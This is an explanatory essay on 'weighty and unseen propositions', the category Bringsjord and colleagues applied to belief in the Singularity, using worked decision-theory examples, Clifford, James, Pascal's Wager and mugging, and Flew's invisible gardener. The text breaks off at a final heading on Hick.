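# Weighty and unseen propositions: when a belief about something not yet observed should change what people do

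## What "weighty and unseen" means and where the idea comes from

A proposition is weighty if its truth, or the knowledge that it was coming true, would make rational people significantly change their beliefs and behaviour. It is unseen if it concerns beings or events that nobody has yet been able to observe. The standard examples of propositions that are both weighty and unseen are religious, such as the claims that Jesus rose from the dead and that he will return. Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and artificial intelligence at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, set out the category with Alexander Bringsjord in 2011, and they revised it with Paul Bello of the US Office of Naval Research in 2012. They wanted to apply it to the claim that machines vastly more intelligent than people will arrive before long.

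Anyone who considers such a proposition has to decide whether to believe it and whether to act on it. The answers can differ, because whether it is sensible to act depends on the stakes as well as the evidence.

### From abstract to chapter

Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord published the category of weighty and unseen propositions in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, an extended abstract written for a call for essays. The call, *The Singularity Hypothesis*, came from Eden, Søraker, Moor and colleagues, who wanted scientific and philosophical analysis of the "technological singularity", a popular name for a runaway growth in machine intelligence. Abstracts of 500 to 1,000 words were due by 15 January 2011. The Bringsjords define fideism as the view that one ought to believe a weighty and unseen proposition despite having little or no evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's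 *Fideism* gives the word a wider sense, in which faith is independent of reason or even opposed to it.

Bello joined them for the full chapter, which kept the title (Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello, 2012). They concluded that believers in the Singularity are fideists, but allowed that the Singularity may still happen. The book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, has a 2012 copyright, but Springer released the electronic edition on 3 April 2013 and the hardcover ten days later, which is why Selmer Bringsjord's laboratory, the RAIR Lab (2022), lists the chapter under 2013. The chapter is in the fourth part, "Skepticism", according to the contents list that Eric Steinhart, one of the editors, posted as *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Two short replies follow it, one by Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist whose 1993 essay did much to spread the idea of a singularity, and one by the futurist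 Michael Anissimov.

The RAIR Lab list includes two further works on the subject: a 2012 article by Selmer Bringsjord alone, "Belief in The Singularity is Logically Brittle", and a 2017 chapter by both Bringsjords, "The Singularity Business", on the economics of a world full of AI. The category itself, however, is based on the abstract and the 2012 chapter, and their wordings differ in ways that matter.

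### Believing in an event

Bringsjord and colleagues admit that "belief in the Singularity" is a slightly odd phrase. Philosophers usually take the object of a belief to be a proposition, the content of a "that" clause, and the Singularity is an event. Only a claim about an event, such as the claim that an eclipse will happen on Tuesday, can be true or false. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore interpret belief in the Singularity as the belief that it will occur, and belief in the Resurrection as the belief that Jesus rose from the dead. They treat belief in a person in much the same way. For example, Knox, who believes in General Washington, believes among other things that Washington is competent. They grant that believing in a person involves more than this.

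The translation matters for the rest of their case because only a proposition can be the conclusion of an argument or have a probability. The drawback is that the framework assesses only the belief that, for example, the Second Coming will happen, though a believer may also long for it and organize their whole life around it.

### The definition, clause by clause

In both versions the authors plead lack of space for a rigorous definition and add that examples make one unnecessary. They then offer something fairly close to a definition anyway. In the 2012 wording, a proposition is weighty and unseen when it "directly and immediately" entails that some being exists or that some event occurs, and when that being or event meets two conditions:

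1. If it came about, or if people knew it was on its way, it "would cause rational agents to significantly alter their beliefs and their behavior".
2. It "involves beings as of yet invisible".

One proposition entails another when the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. Bringsjord and colleagues do not explain "directly and immediately", but the words plausibly exclude propositions that entail a momentous event only when combined with a further fact. "Jesus rose from the dead" entails the Resurrection by itself, while "Every sentence of the Nicene Creed is true" entails it only given what the creed contains. Without some such restriction, the category would include many remarks about books and speakers.

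Condition (1) has two triggers, the event happening and people knowing that it is coming. The second is needed because a future event can change what people do well before it happens. For example, people who learn that a flood is coming can leave town beforehand. Neither trigger perfectly fits a past event such as the Resurrection, which is not coming and, if it happened, has already happened. The sensible reading is that rational people would change their beliefs and behaviour if they learned that it had happened.

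This condition is also the part of the definition that changed most. In 2011 the two Bringsjords required only that the being or event be "by nearly any metric weighty (or profound)", and did not name a metric. That wording could cover a collision between two remote galaxies, which involves vast mass and energy but would change almost nobody's plans. The 2012 version excludes the collision because it defines weight by what rational agents would do. It also excludes superstitions. Some people stay at home on Friday the 13th, but the date gives a rational person no reason to. The chapter keeps the phrase "by nearly any metric", but the definition now depends on it less.

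Bringsjord and colleagues then quickly apply the test to the Singularity. They observe that people who expect it often rearrange their thinking and consider how to prepare, and they name the philosopher David Chalmers as a level-headed example. This is evidence of how some believers behave, but the test is about how rational agents would behave if the proposition were true. Still, it is hard to imagine rational agents carrying on as before if the Singularity were coming.

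Condition (2) also changed, though less noticeably. The abstract requires the being or event to be invisible so far, whereas the chapter requires the event to involve invisible beings. The chapter argues that the Singularity easily meets this condition because nobody has seen a machine immeasurably smarter than a human, and adds that such machines might stay invisible even after they arrive.

### Hebrews and the creeds

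Much of the term's meaning comes from the examples used to explain it, starting with Hebrews 11:1, a New Testament verse that describes faith as being "sure of what we hope for" and "certain of what we do not see". What people earnestly hope for must matter to them, so it is weighty, and what they do not see is unseen. Hope is an imperfect match for weightiness, because people hope for good things, whereas an event that everyone dreads can change rational behaviour just as much, and the 2012 conditions do not include hope.

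The chapter by Bringsjord and colleagues then turns from the verse to the creeds, ancient summaries of Christian belief such as the Apostles' Creed and the Nicene Creed. Following the philosopher Richard Swinburne, they identify orthodox Christianity with the claims in those creeds, and they use the major miracles among them, including the Resurrection and the virgin birth, as their model cases. The German philosopher Leibniz had called these miracles the "oracles" of God. A miracle in this sense has to matter, and they cite Timothy McGrew's survey of the philosophical literature on miracles to note that nobody would use the word for a minor breach of physical law in some remote and lifeless corner of the universe. They use Christianity rather than Judaism or Islam because they know it better and Western philosophers have written more about it.

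Defining a class by pointing at its members is called ostensive definition. Its weakness is that a reader who sees only the examples cannot tell which of their shared features a new case must have. The creedal miracles are weighty and unseen, but they are also supernatural, rest on testimony, and belong to a religion with an organised body of believers. The paper settles the most important doubt, whether a new case must be supernatural, by denying that the Singularity is supernatural and claiming a parallel only in structure.

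### Distance in time

The chapter adds a third property, being temporally removed, which is not in the abstract. An event is temporally removed if it lies beyond the recent past or the immediate future. The chapter treats this as clear enough to need no analysis and instead lists examples: the Resurrection, the First World War, the American Revolutionary War, the death of Adolf Hitler, a huge earthquake that drops much of California into the Pacific, the Second Coming, and the arrival in 2020 of aliens more intelligent than most living Norwegians. It abbreviates "weighty, unseen, and temporally removed" to "wutr".

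Whether a proposition is temporally removed depends on when it is stated. The aliens' arrival was some way off in 2012, but in 2020 it was due, and it did not happen. In his reply, Vinge accepted all three labels for the Singularity and wrote that it would remain temporally removed until it occurred. That is too strong under the paper's wording, since a Singularity due next week would be in the immediate future.

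Bringsjord and colleagues use their list only to illustrate distance in time. Applying the other two conditions to four of the entries separates them:

| Event | Weighty | Unseen | Temporally removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Resurrection | Yes | Yes, for later generations | Yes, in the past |
| The Second Coming | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless one expects it imminently |
| The First World War | Yes | No | Yes, in the past |
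| Much of California falling into the sea | Yes | As an event, yes; but it involves no unseen beings | Yes, in the future |

The First World War changed the beliefs and conduct of whole nations and is now remote, but millions of people saw it and cameras recorded it. However, the miracles are described as invisible at least to generations living long afterwards, and by that standard the war is becoming invisible too, along with nearly all of history. Condition (2) still keeps the war out of the class, because soldiers are an entirely visible kind of being.

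The earthquake qualifies under the 2011 wording because nobody has yet observed it, but not under the 2012 wording, because it involves no invisible beings. The broader 2011 sense is more useful, particularly for forecasts, which are often about a change in the world rather than a new kind of creature. In that sense, the earthquake belongs in the same class as the Second Coming, even though people have observed many earthquakes but nothing like a Second Coming.

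### The Singularity proposition and transformative AI

"Singularity" has several meanings. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses it for an explosion of intelligence in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one. He traces the argument for this to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in another chapter of the same book, describe a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-level AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Thorstad (2024) lists Chalmers and Nick Bostrom among the philosophers who have defended such hypotheses at length.

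Bringsjord and colleagues chose a simpler proposition, S, which claims that machines vastly more intelligent than humans will arrive within a century. It leaves out the uploading of human minds, which some writers include in the Singularity, and it does not specify how the machines come about, so either gradual progress or an intelligence explosion could make it true. They call the deadline "hyper-charitable", and most of the forecasts they cite give much earlier dates. Good expected the event by 2000, Vinge between 2005 and 2030, Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021 and Ray Kurzweil in 2030. Chalmers spoke of centuries, which they thought too long to count as foreseeable.

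Much of the discussion since then has concerned transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, whether or not it is superintelligent. In their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*, the economists Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek make the same comparison and describe the technology rather than strictly define it. They borrow their description from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote of a "country of geniuses in a data center", made up of millions of systems at or above the level of the brightest human minds, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. They asked the contributors to a conference in September 2025 to assume that such a technology exists, whether or not they believed it would, and to work out what follows. They reasoned that a scenario with a non-zero probability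 and such large consequences deserves analysis.

The Singularity proposition is about how intelligent the machines are, while transformative AI is about their effect on society. Machines no cleverer than an ordinary accountant could transform an economy if they were cheap and numerous enough. A vastly superhuman machine that never left its laboratory would make S true but might not transform society. So evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

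### Three tools for weighing such claims

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who trusts a forecast of a 30% chance of rain has a credence of 0.3 that it will rain. If one claim entails another, a person's credence in the second must be at least as high as their credence in the first. For example, if vastly superhuman machines arrive by 2030, then they arrive within a century of 2012, so a person whose credence in the 2030 date is 0.2 must have a credence of at least 0.2 in the Singularity proposition. A late deadline is charitable in the sense that it can make the claim easier to believe but never harder.

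Bayes' rule describes how evidence should move a credence. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 that her housemate is home, and then sees a light in his window. His light is on nine evenings in ten when he is home and one in ten when he is out, so the Bayes factor is 0.9 divided by 0.1, which is 9. Multiplying her prior odds of 1 to 4 by 9 gives odds of 9 to 4, which raises her credence to 9/13, or about 0.69. If the light were equally likely to be on whether he was home or out, the Bayes factor would be 1 and seeing the light would not change her credence.

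Expected value connects credence to action. It is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a traveller buying a £100 train ticket can pay £15 more to make it refundable. If her credence that she will have to cancel is 0.3, the option saves her £30 on average and costs £15, so she should buy it even though she thinks she will probably travel. If her credence is 0.1, the average saving is only £10, so she should not.

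## When a proposition is weighty enough to change what one does

Condition (1) of the definition describes what rational agents would do once they were no longer in doubt about a proposition. Until then, they need a rule based on both the stakes and the evidence.

### The threshold credence

Suppose that a shopkeeper in a river town is considering the proposition P, that the river will flood the town this winter. If he carries on as usual and the flood comes, he loses stock worth £50,000. He could prepare by spending £1,000 on sandbags, which would cut the damage to £10,000. In thousands of pounds, the outcomes are:

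| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on | −50 | 0 |
| Prepare | −11 | −1 |

If the flood comes, he is 39 better off for having prepared. Call this benefit b. If it does not come, he has wasted 1, which is the cost c. When his credence in the flood is p, preparing has the higher expected value if

p × b > (1 − p) × c

and rearranging this gives

p > c / (b + c)

The threshold credence is therefore c / (b + c), which here is 1 / (39 + 1), or 2.5%. If his credence is 10%, carrying on has an expected value of 0.1 × −50 = −5, and preparing has an expected value of 0.1 × −11 + 0.9 × −1 = −2. He should buy the sandbags even though he thinks there is a 90% chance he won't need them. If his credence is only 1%, the values are −0.5 for carrying on and −1.1 for preparing, so he should not buy them.

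The threshold depends on the ratio of b to c, not on their size. If the defences cost a hundred times as much and prevented a hundred times as much damage, the threshold would still be 2.5%. So an argument for a precaution has to include how much it costs and how much of the danger it would remove, as well as how terrible the danger is. The calculation also assumes that losing £50,000 is exactly fifty times as bad as losing £1,000. If losing £50,000 would bankrupt the shopkeeper, it is more than fifty times as bad, and his threshold is lower.

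Condition (1) corresponds to a credence of 100%. At that point he compares −11 with −50 and prepares, so the flood is weighty. With only the two options in the table, he would have nothing left to change if he had already bought sandbags at a credence of 10%. But suppose he could also move all his stock to a warehouse on a hill for £6,000, and lose nothing further whether or not the river rose. Compared with sandbags, the warehouse saves him £5,000 if the flood comes and costs him £5,000 more if it does not, so the threshold for choosing it is 50%. He should carry on below 2.5%, buy sandbags between 2.5% and 50%, and hire the warehouse above that. If he had bought sandbags at 10%, learning that the flood was definitely coming would still lead him to hire the warehouse.

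### Weight and the acts available

Suppose instead that sandbags do nothing to stop this river. Preparing then yields −51 if the flood comes and −1 if it does not, so in either case it is worse than carrying on. No credence in the flood could make preparing worthwhile, even though the flood would be just as destructive.

A catastrophe that nobody can affect may matter greatly without changing much of what people do. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable long before it burns out, billions of years from now. People who learn of this go on paying into their pensions, so the proposition is hardly weighty. If the same event were due next year, people still could not prevent it, but they would spend their savings and visit their relatives. So a proposition can change behaviour even if nobody can prevent the harm.

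Weight can also change when people invent something. In 1800 nobody could have deflected an asteroid on course for the Earth. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit, so governments could now do much more with an early warning, though a private citizen could do little more than before. Condition (1) does not specify which "rational agents" it means, and a proposition that is weighty for a government may not be weighty for a private citizen.

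### Acting without believing

The shopkeeper's threshold of 2.5% is far below what belief normally requires. Even the least demanding form of rationalism that Bringsjord and colleagues describe calls for an argument whose premises are each more likely true than false. They set decision theory aside in a footnote, where they say that someone who agrees with Pascal's Wager may decide to believe a counterbalanced proposition, one with equal evidence on each side, because not believing could bring an infinite loss. They describe this as fideism "forced" by the stakes.

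However, the footnote is only about whether high stakes can give someone a reason to believe. The shopkeeper can keep his credence in a flood at 10%, say truthfully that he expects a dry winter, and still buy the sandbags. An argument that people should not believe a weighty proposition therefore does not settle whether they should prepare for it.

Even the best-known strict rule about belief is compatible with this. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the English mathematician W. K. Clifford argues that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". He gives the example of a shipowner who suspects that his old ship is unsafe. Because an overhaul would be expensive, the owner talks himself out of his doubts and sends the ship to sea full of emigrants, sincerely believing that it is sound. It sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds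 him guilty of the deaths because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had, and would have held him just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

Clifford considers the objection that only the owner's action was wrong, since a man could be certain that his ship was sound and still have her inspected. He agrees that the owner should have done so, but replies that someone who has already made up his mind cannot investigate fairly. He also argues that careless belief spreads and that a society which stops testing what it hears will sink back into savagery. The threshold formula gives a simpler reason to blame the shipowner. The expense of an overhaul was small compared with the loss of the passengers' lives, so he should have paid for one even if he had only a small credence that the ship was unsound.

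Clifford allows that it can be a duty to "act upon probabilities" when the evidence does not justify belief, because people often get the evidence they lack by acting and watching what happens. That reason would justify a trial voyage in calm water more easily than buying sandbags, since the shopkeeper learns nothing from buying them about whether the river will rise. But Clifford's rule forbids only beliefs, so buying sandbags on a credence of 10% does not break it.

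### James's genuine option

The American philosopher William James wrote the most famous reply to Clifford. James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), calls a decision between two hypotheses an option, and he calls an option genuine if it has three features:

- **Living:** both hypotheses strike the person as real possibilities. James's audience could not take seriously the claims of the Mahdi, a messianic figure in Islam, but he thought an Arab could, even one who was not a follower.
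- **Forced:** there is no way to avoid choosing. Going out with or without an umbrella is not a forced option, because one can stay at home. Accepting a truth or going without it is.
- **Momentous:** the opportunity is unique, the stake is significant and the decision is hard to reverse. James's example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole.

Of these, being momentous is closest to being weighty, but it has extra requirements. If floods threaten the town every winter and the merchant refunds unused sandbags, James would call the shopkeeper's decision trivial, even though the flood is weighty. The extra requirements help in deciding when to act. If the shopkeeper can still buy sandbags in time after the river starts to rise, waiting is probably his best choice. The case for acting early is strongest when waiting would mean losing the chance to act.

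Whether an option is living depends on the person, and James measures it by their willingness to act. Weight does not depend on anyone's willingness, because condition (1) concerns what rational agents would do if the proposition were true. A proposition can therefore be weighty even for people who find it absurd. This is an advantage, since James admits that an opinion's prestige can make it seem possible or impossible to people who have barely looked at the evidence.

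James argues that a person who suspends judgement is also taking a risk. He compares the religious sceptic to a man who puts off proposing marriage until he is sure that the woman will prove an angel, and who loses her as surely as if he had married someone else. James is right that doing nothing can be risky. A shopkeeper who has no opinion about whether the river will flood, and does nothing, will lose £50,000 if it does. But the shopkeeper can also buy sandbags while suspending judgement, so having to choose what to do does not force him to believe anything.

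James argues that when the intellect cannot settle a genuine option, a person's "passional nature" (their hopes, fears and desires) may and must decide it. He points out that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. Clifford puts avoiding errors first, which James likens to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. James also argues that some facts depend on people believing in them beforehand. A few robbers can loot a whole train because they trust one another, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If the passengers trusted one another to rise together, they would stop the robbery.

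According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God*, James's case also rests on propositions whose evidence is available only to people who already believe them. Friendship works this way, since someone who demands proof of goodwill before being friendly may never receive any, and James suggests that religion may too.

The train example does not apply to most weighty and unseen propositions. Trust can stop a robbery, but believing in a flood does not make the river rise, and believing in the Resurrection cannot affect whether it happened. A prediction about what engineers will build is a partial exception, because people who believe it may start building it. The argument about hidden evidence applies more widely, but if only believers can see the evidence, other people cannot easily tell whether the believers have discovered something or persuaded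 themselves.

The philosopher John Hick complained that James gives people a licence for wishful thinking. James's defenders reply that he allows it only where the evidence leaves the question open. Even with that limit, hoping that something is true does not make it more probable. In a thought experiment from the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, aliens threaten to destroy humanity unless Clifford comes to believe something for which he lacks adequate evidence, and they give him pills that will produce the belief. He should obviously take them. The threat gives him a reason to acquire the belief, but no evidence that it is true.

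### Belief and acceptance

James ties belief more closely to action. In a note to his essay he writes that belief "is measured by action", so anyone who forbids people to believe in religion also forbids them to act as if it were true. Many later philosophers avoid this conclusion by distinguishing belief from acceptance. To accept a proposition is to use it as a premise when deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. People can usually choose what to accept, but they cannot believe something just by deciding to. For example, a gambler may feel sure that a fair coin is due to land tails after seven heads, but still refuse to accept this when he bets.

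In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that acceptance can reasonably vary with the situation. The shopkeeper might take the flood for granted when he decides where to store his most valuable goods, but not when a friend offers him an even bet on it. He will move the goods, so he is not just pretending or supposing for the sake of argument.

Acceptance saves people from calculating with probabilities, but it can also make them overreact. If the shopkeeper accepts outright that the flood is coming, he will hire the warehouse, because losing 6 is better than losing 11. But his credence is only 10%, which gives sandbags an expected value of −2 and the warehouse −6. He does better to plan with the 10%, or to accept something weaker, such as that the risk is high enough to justify sandbags. Likewise, anyone who thinks a weighty proposition is worth preparing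 for does not have to act as if they were certain of it.

Acceptance and belief can also be hard to keep apart in practice. People who regularly act as if something were true often come to believe it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this as a problem for anyone who wants to live a religious life based on hope alone. Pascal advised people who could not believe in God to take holy water and have masses said because he expected belief to follow.

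### Pascal's Wager

Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, argued that people should bet on God's existence even if reason cannot show that God exists. The philosopher Ian Hacking described this as "the first well-understood contribution to decision theory", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* records. Bartha (2007), in *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, gives the standard table, in which f₂, f₃ and f₄ are any finite values:

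| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₃ | f₄ |

If the probability that God exists is above zero, wagering for God has infinite expected value and wagering against has only finite expected value. In the threshold formula, c / (b + c), the benefit b grows without limit while the cost c stays finite, so the threshold falls to zero. The strength of the evidence then no longer matters, unless it rules God out completely.

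The many-gods objection is that the table leaves out other possible sources of infinite reward. Someone could write the same table for Islam or for a rival Christian sect. James makes a similar point by imagining the Mahdi offering infinite happiness to those who confess him, but he concludes that such offers fail because the hypothesis is dead for his audience. Once the table includes a second god who rewards only his own followers, wagering on either god has infinite expected value, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

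Some defenders reply that the Wager still favours belief in some god over atheism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* gives two answers. An infinite reward could come from something that is not a god, such as a pleasure machine that works for believers and atheists alike. Or there could be a perverse god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who do not. Pascal's defenders cannot dismiss these possibilities merely for being improbable, because his argument works for any probability above zero. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God* also concludes that appealing to belief in God in general does not solve the problem.

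Infinite values cause trouble for Pascal's wager even if there is only one possible god. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of an infinite expected value is still infinite, so tossing the coin is as good as wagering outright. The same is true of going for a walk, if there is a small chance that the walk will lead to wagering for God. Every act that might lead to wagering for God is then equally good, so Pascal has given no reason to prefer wagering outright.

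Bartha answers this objection by comparing outcomes through ratios, which he calls relative utilities. A half chance of salvation is then worth half as much as a full chance, even though salvation is infinitely better than any earthly good, so wagering outright beats tossing the coin. This does not solve the problem of rival gods. If several gods offer comparable rewards, the choice between them again depends on evidence about which is most probable.

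### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Replacing the infinite reward with an enormous one avoids the paradoxes of infinity, but a similar problem remains. Eliezer Yudkowsky named it Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Nick Bostrom published a well-known version in 2009. An unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a fantastic reward. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to the man, the stranger promises a thousand trillion extra happy days, and the man puts the chance that the stranger will deliver at one in a trillion. Handing over the wallet then gains him a thousand happy days on average and loses him one. If the man becomes more suspicious, the stranger can offset this by promising more days.

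Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that for any modest good one could have for certain, and any probability above zero, however small, there is some good so large that having that probability of getting it would be better. Maximizing expected value is fanatical if there is no upper limit to how good an outcome can be.

There is a serious argument for fanaticism, though most people think it would be foolish to hand over the wallet. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one life for certain. Slightly reducing the chance again to save ten times as many lives also seems better. After about 2,750 such steps, the chance of saving anyone has fallen below one in a trillion, yet every step looked like an improvement. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas analyse sequences like this in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Anyone who rejects the last gamble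 must either say that at some step a tiny reduction in the chance outweighs any increase in the number of lives, however large, or deny that a series of improvements always ends in something better, and both are hard to accept. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) goes further, arguing that avoiding fanaticism has worse consequences than embracing it.

The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any probability below one in 10,000. But small risks add up. The chance of a fatal crash on any one car journey is far below Buffon's limit, so someone who followed his rule on every journey would never wear a seat belt, even though the risk over a lifetime is considerable.

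Another way is to put an upper limit on value, so that each additional life or happy day eventually adds less than the one before. Beyond some point, promising more then makes almost no difference. But if value levels off as the total grows, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much value already exists elsewhere, so a doctor choosing between two treatments might need to know how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt.

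A more modest answer is that larger promises deserve less credence. If the man's credence falls at least as fast as the stranger's offer rises, the stranger gains nothing by raising it. This is a sensible way to treat strangers who can promise any amount, but it is less clear why it should apply to natural dangers, which nobody made up to get money.

The usual case for following expected value is also weaker when probabilities are tiny. A shopkeeper who follows it every winter will probably come out ahead over his career, because good and bad luck tend to even out. But a person who takes one-in-a-trillion gambles all their life will almost certainly lose every one. People also can't reliably tell a probability of one in a trillion from one in a thousand trillion, yet the decision can depend on the difference.

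None of these difficulties affects the shopkeeper's decision about sandbags. His threshold is 2.5%, and people routinely insure against less likely events, such as their house burning down this year. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss a precaution as Pascal's mugging just because the danger is improbable and the stakes are large. The comparison is fair when the probability is so small that no evidence could support a particular figure and the case for acting rests entirely on the size of the stakes.

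### Whether stakes affect knowledge

So far, the stakes have affected what people should do but not what they know. Some philosophers think the stakes affect knowledge too, a view called pragmatic encroachment. On this view, the more that is at stake for someone, the more evidence they need to know a proposition.

In *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005), Jason Stanley describes Hannah, who drives past her bank on a Friday and sees a long queue. She remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago, so she plans to come back tomorrow. If nothing depends on when she pays in her cheque, it seems natural to say that she knows the bank will be open. But if she will miss an important payment unless she pays it in by Saturday, it seems that she does not know and ought to check, although her evidence is the same.

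Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath support the view with a principle that connects knowledge to action: if someone knows a proposition, it is rational for them to act as if it were true. Suppose the shopkeeper is 99% sure there will be no flood. His 1% credence in a flood is below the threshold of 2.5%, so he can rationally act as if there will be none. Now suppose he has ten times as much stock, so that a flood would cost him £500,000 if he carried on and £100,000 plus the price of the sandbags if he prepared. The benefit of preparing rises to £399,000 while the cost stays at £1,000, so the threshold falls to 0.25%. His 1% credence is now above the threshold, and he can no longer rationally act as if there will be no flood. According to the principle, he therefore no longer knows that there will be none, although he has learned nothing new about the river.

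Pragmatic encroachment works against people who confidently dismiss weighty propositions as well as those who confidently believe them. It is harder to know that a proposition is false if a mistake would lead to heavy losses, and harder to know that it is true if acting on it would also lead to heavy losses. Pragmatic encroachment therefore does not support believing something because it would be momentous if true.

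Critics reply that knowledge depends only on factors connected with truth, such as evidence and reliability. They find it strange that a man could lose his knowledge of the river by buying more stock and regain it by selling some. They also reject the principle that connects knowledge to action, and Jessica Brown offers the counterexample of a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but should still check the patient's notes before operating. On this account, Hannah may know that the bank will be open and still have good reason to check.

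Surveys also cast doubt on the cases that make encroachment attractive. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose and a large group of colleagues gave people in more than a dozen countries a version of the bank story. They found little sign that higher stakes made people less willing to say that the character knew.

The critics' account of the shopkeeper is simpler. Because he has more stock to lose, he should buy sandbags at a lower probability of flooding than before, which fully explains why he should buy them now. His credence in the flood is still 1%, and only news about the river should change it.

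## What it is for something to be unseen and distant in time

The shopkeeper can get news about the river because the river is there to measure. When nobody has observed something, the evidence people can get about it depends on why nobody has observed it.

### Four ways of being unseen

In their 2011 abstract, Bringsjord and Bringsjord require the being or event to be "as of yet invisible". The phrase covers at least four situations.

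Some events are unseen because everyone who saw them is dead. Pliny the Younger watched Vesuvius erupt in AD 79 from across the Bay of Naples and described it in two letters. We still have his testimony, as well as the ash and the bodies at Pompeii. Nobody will see that eruption in the future, so the words "as of yet" do not suit it, though people may still dig up more evidence. The Resurrection, if it happened, is another such event, although nearly all the evidence for it is testimony.

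Other propositions are about a being that nobody has observed, at least according to doubters. The evidence then has to come from what the being does. A monster in a Scottish loch would eat fish, leave bones and shed DNA into the water, and biologists can look for signs of all three. A god who acts in the world might leave evidence too, but believers would first have to say which events to expect from him.

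A thing can also exist without anyone having detected it, as Neptune did before 1846. It may affect things that people can see, and a better telescope or a search in the right place may reveal it directly. Until a search succeeds, nobody can be sure it exists, but people can check whether those who believe in it can say where to look.

Finally, some things do not exist yet. No instrument could have detected an atomic bomb in 1933. The only evidence available was about its possible causes, such as the laws of physics that would allow it, the materials it would need and the people who might try to build it. The Singularity proposition is also about something that does not exist yet. Not seeing such a thing today is only weak evidence that it will never exist.

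### Traces and causes

The definition of a weighty and unseen proposition and the label "temporally removed" apply equally to past and future events. But people infer past events from their effects and future events from their causes.

The AD 79 eruption of Vesuvius left many separate traces, and one good trace can be enough to show that an event took place. If Pliny's letters had burned, the ash would still be there. The volcano's next eruption has left no traces yet, so volcanologists look for its causes. They measure earthquakes, gas and the swelling of the ground to judge whether magma is rising. These causes don't always lead to an eruption. Between 1982 and 1984 the ground at Pozzuoli, on the other side of Naples, rose by nearly two metres, and the authorities moved about 40,000 people out of the town, but no eruption followed.

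Nobody can influence a past event, so learning about one can change what a rational person does only because of what it implies about the present or future. For example, the destruction of Pompeii is a reason not to build a house on the slopes of Vesuvius. Christians likewise think the Resurrection matters partly because of what it implies about their own fate.

People can sometimes prevent or hasten a future event, which makes forecasts harder to judge afterwards. Suppose engineers predict that a river will flood, the town raises its banks, and the river stays within them. The forecast did not come true, but it may still have been excellent.

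### The invisible gardener

In his 1944 essay "Gods", the philosopher John Wisdom imagined a dispute that no evidence could settle. Two people return to a neglected garden and find a few of the old plants still thriving among the weeds. One thinks a gardener has been coming and the other does not. In the passage quoted in Futility Closet's *The Unseen Gardener* (2011), both have learned the same facts about this garden and about what happens to untended gardens in general, and they expect the same results if they look further. Wisdom asks what difference remains between them. According to *"Gods" Revisited*, he thought such a dispute could go on forever because there is no neutral standpoint from which to decide it.

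In *Theology & Falsification* (1950), the English philosopher Antony Flew turned the story against the believer. In his version, two explorers find flowers and weeds in a jungle clearing, and one says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. After each failure the believer qualifies his claim, until the gardener is invisible, intangible and scentless. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener. Flew called this "death by a thousand qualifications". He thought that people who say God loves us do the same when they see a child dying of cancer and explain that God's love is not like human love.

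Flew starts from the logical point that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so a person who asserts that there is a gardener must be ruling something out. If the believer would accept nothing as evidence against the claim, Flew concludes, he has not asserted anything. Flew therefore asked religious believers what would have to happen, or to have happened, to disprove God's love or existence.

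Flew's challenge applies only to claims that even a perfectly placed witness could not have tested. "Julius Caesar sneezed on the morning he crossed the Rubicon" is either true or false, though nobody will ever find evidence about it. Flew can accept this, because a companion who watched Caesar all morning would have known. Most weighty and unseen propositions are only hard to test now, so the challenge does not apply to them.

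Even the claim that there is an undetectable gardener may not be meaningless, but the believer should become less confident that there is a gardener each time he retreats to a version the evidence can't rule out. Suppose that before the watch he had a credence of 0.45 in an ordinary gardener, 0.05 in an undetectable one and 0.5 in no gardener. The watch would certainly have caught an ordinary gardener, so finding no one rules that possibility out. His credence that there is a gardener should therefore fall from 50% to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%, all of it in an undetectable one.

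### Hick's road

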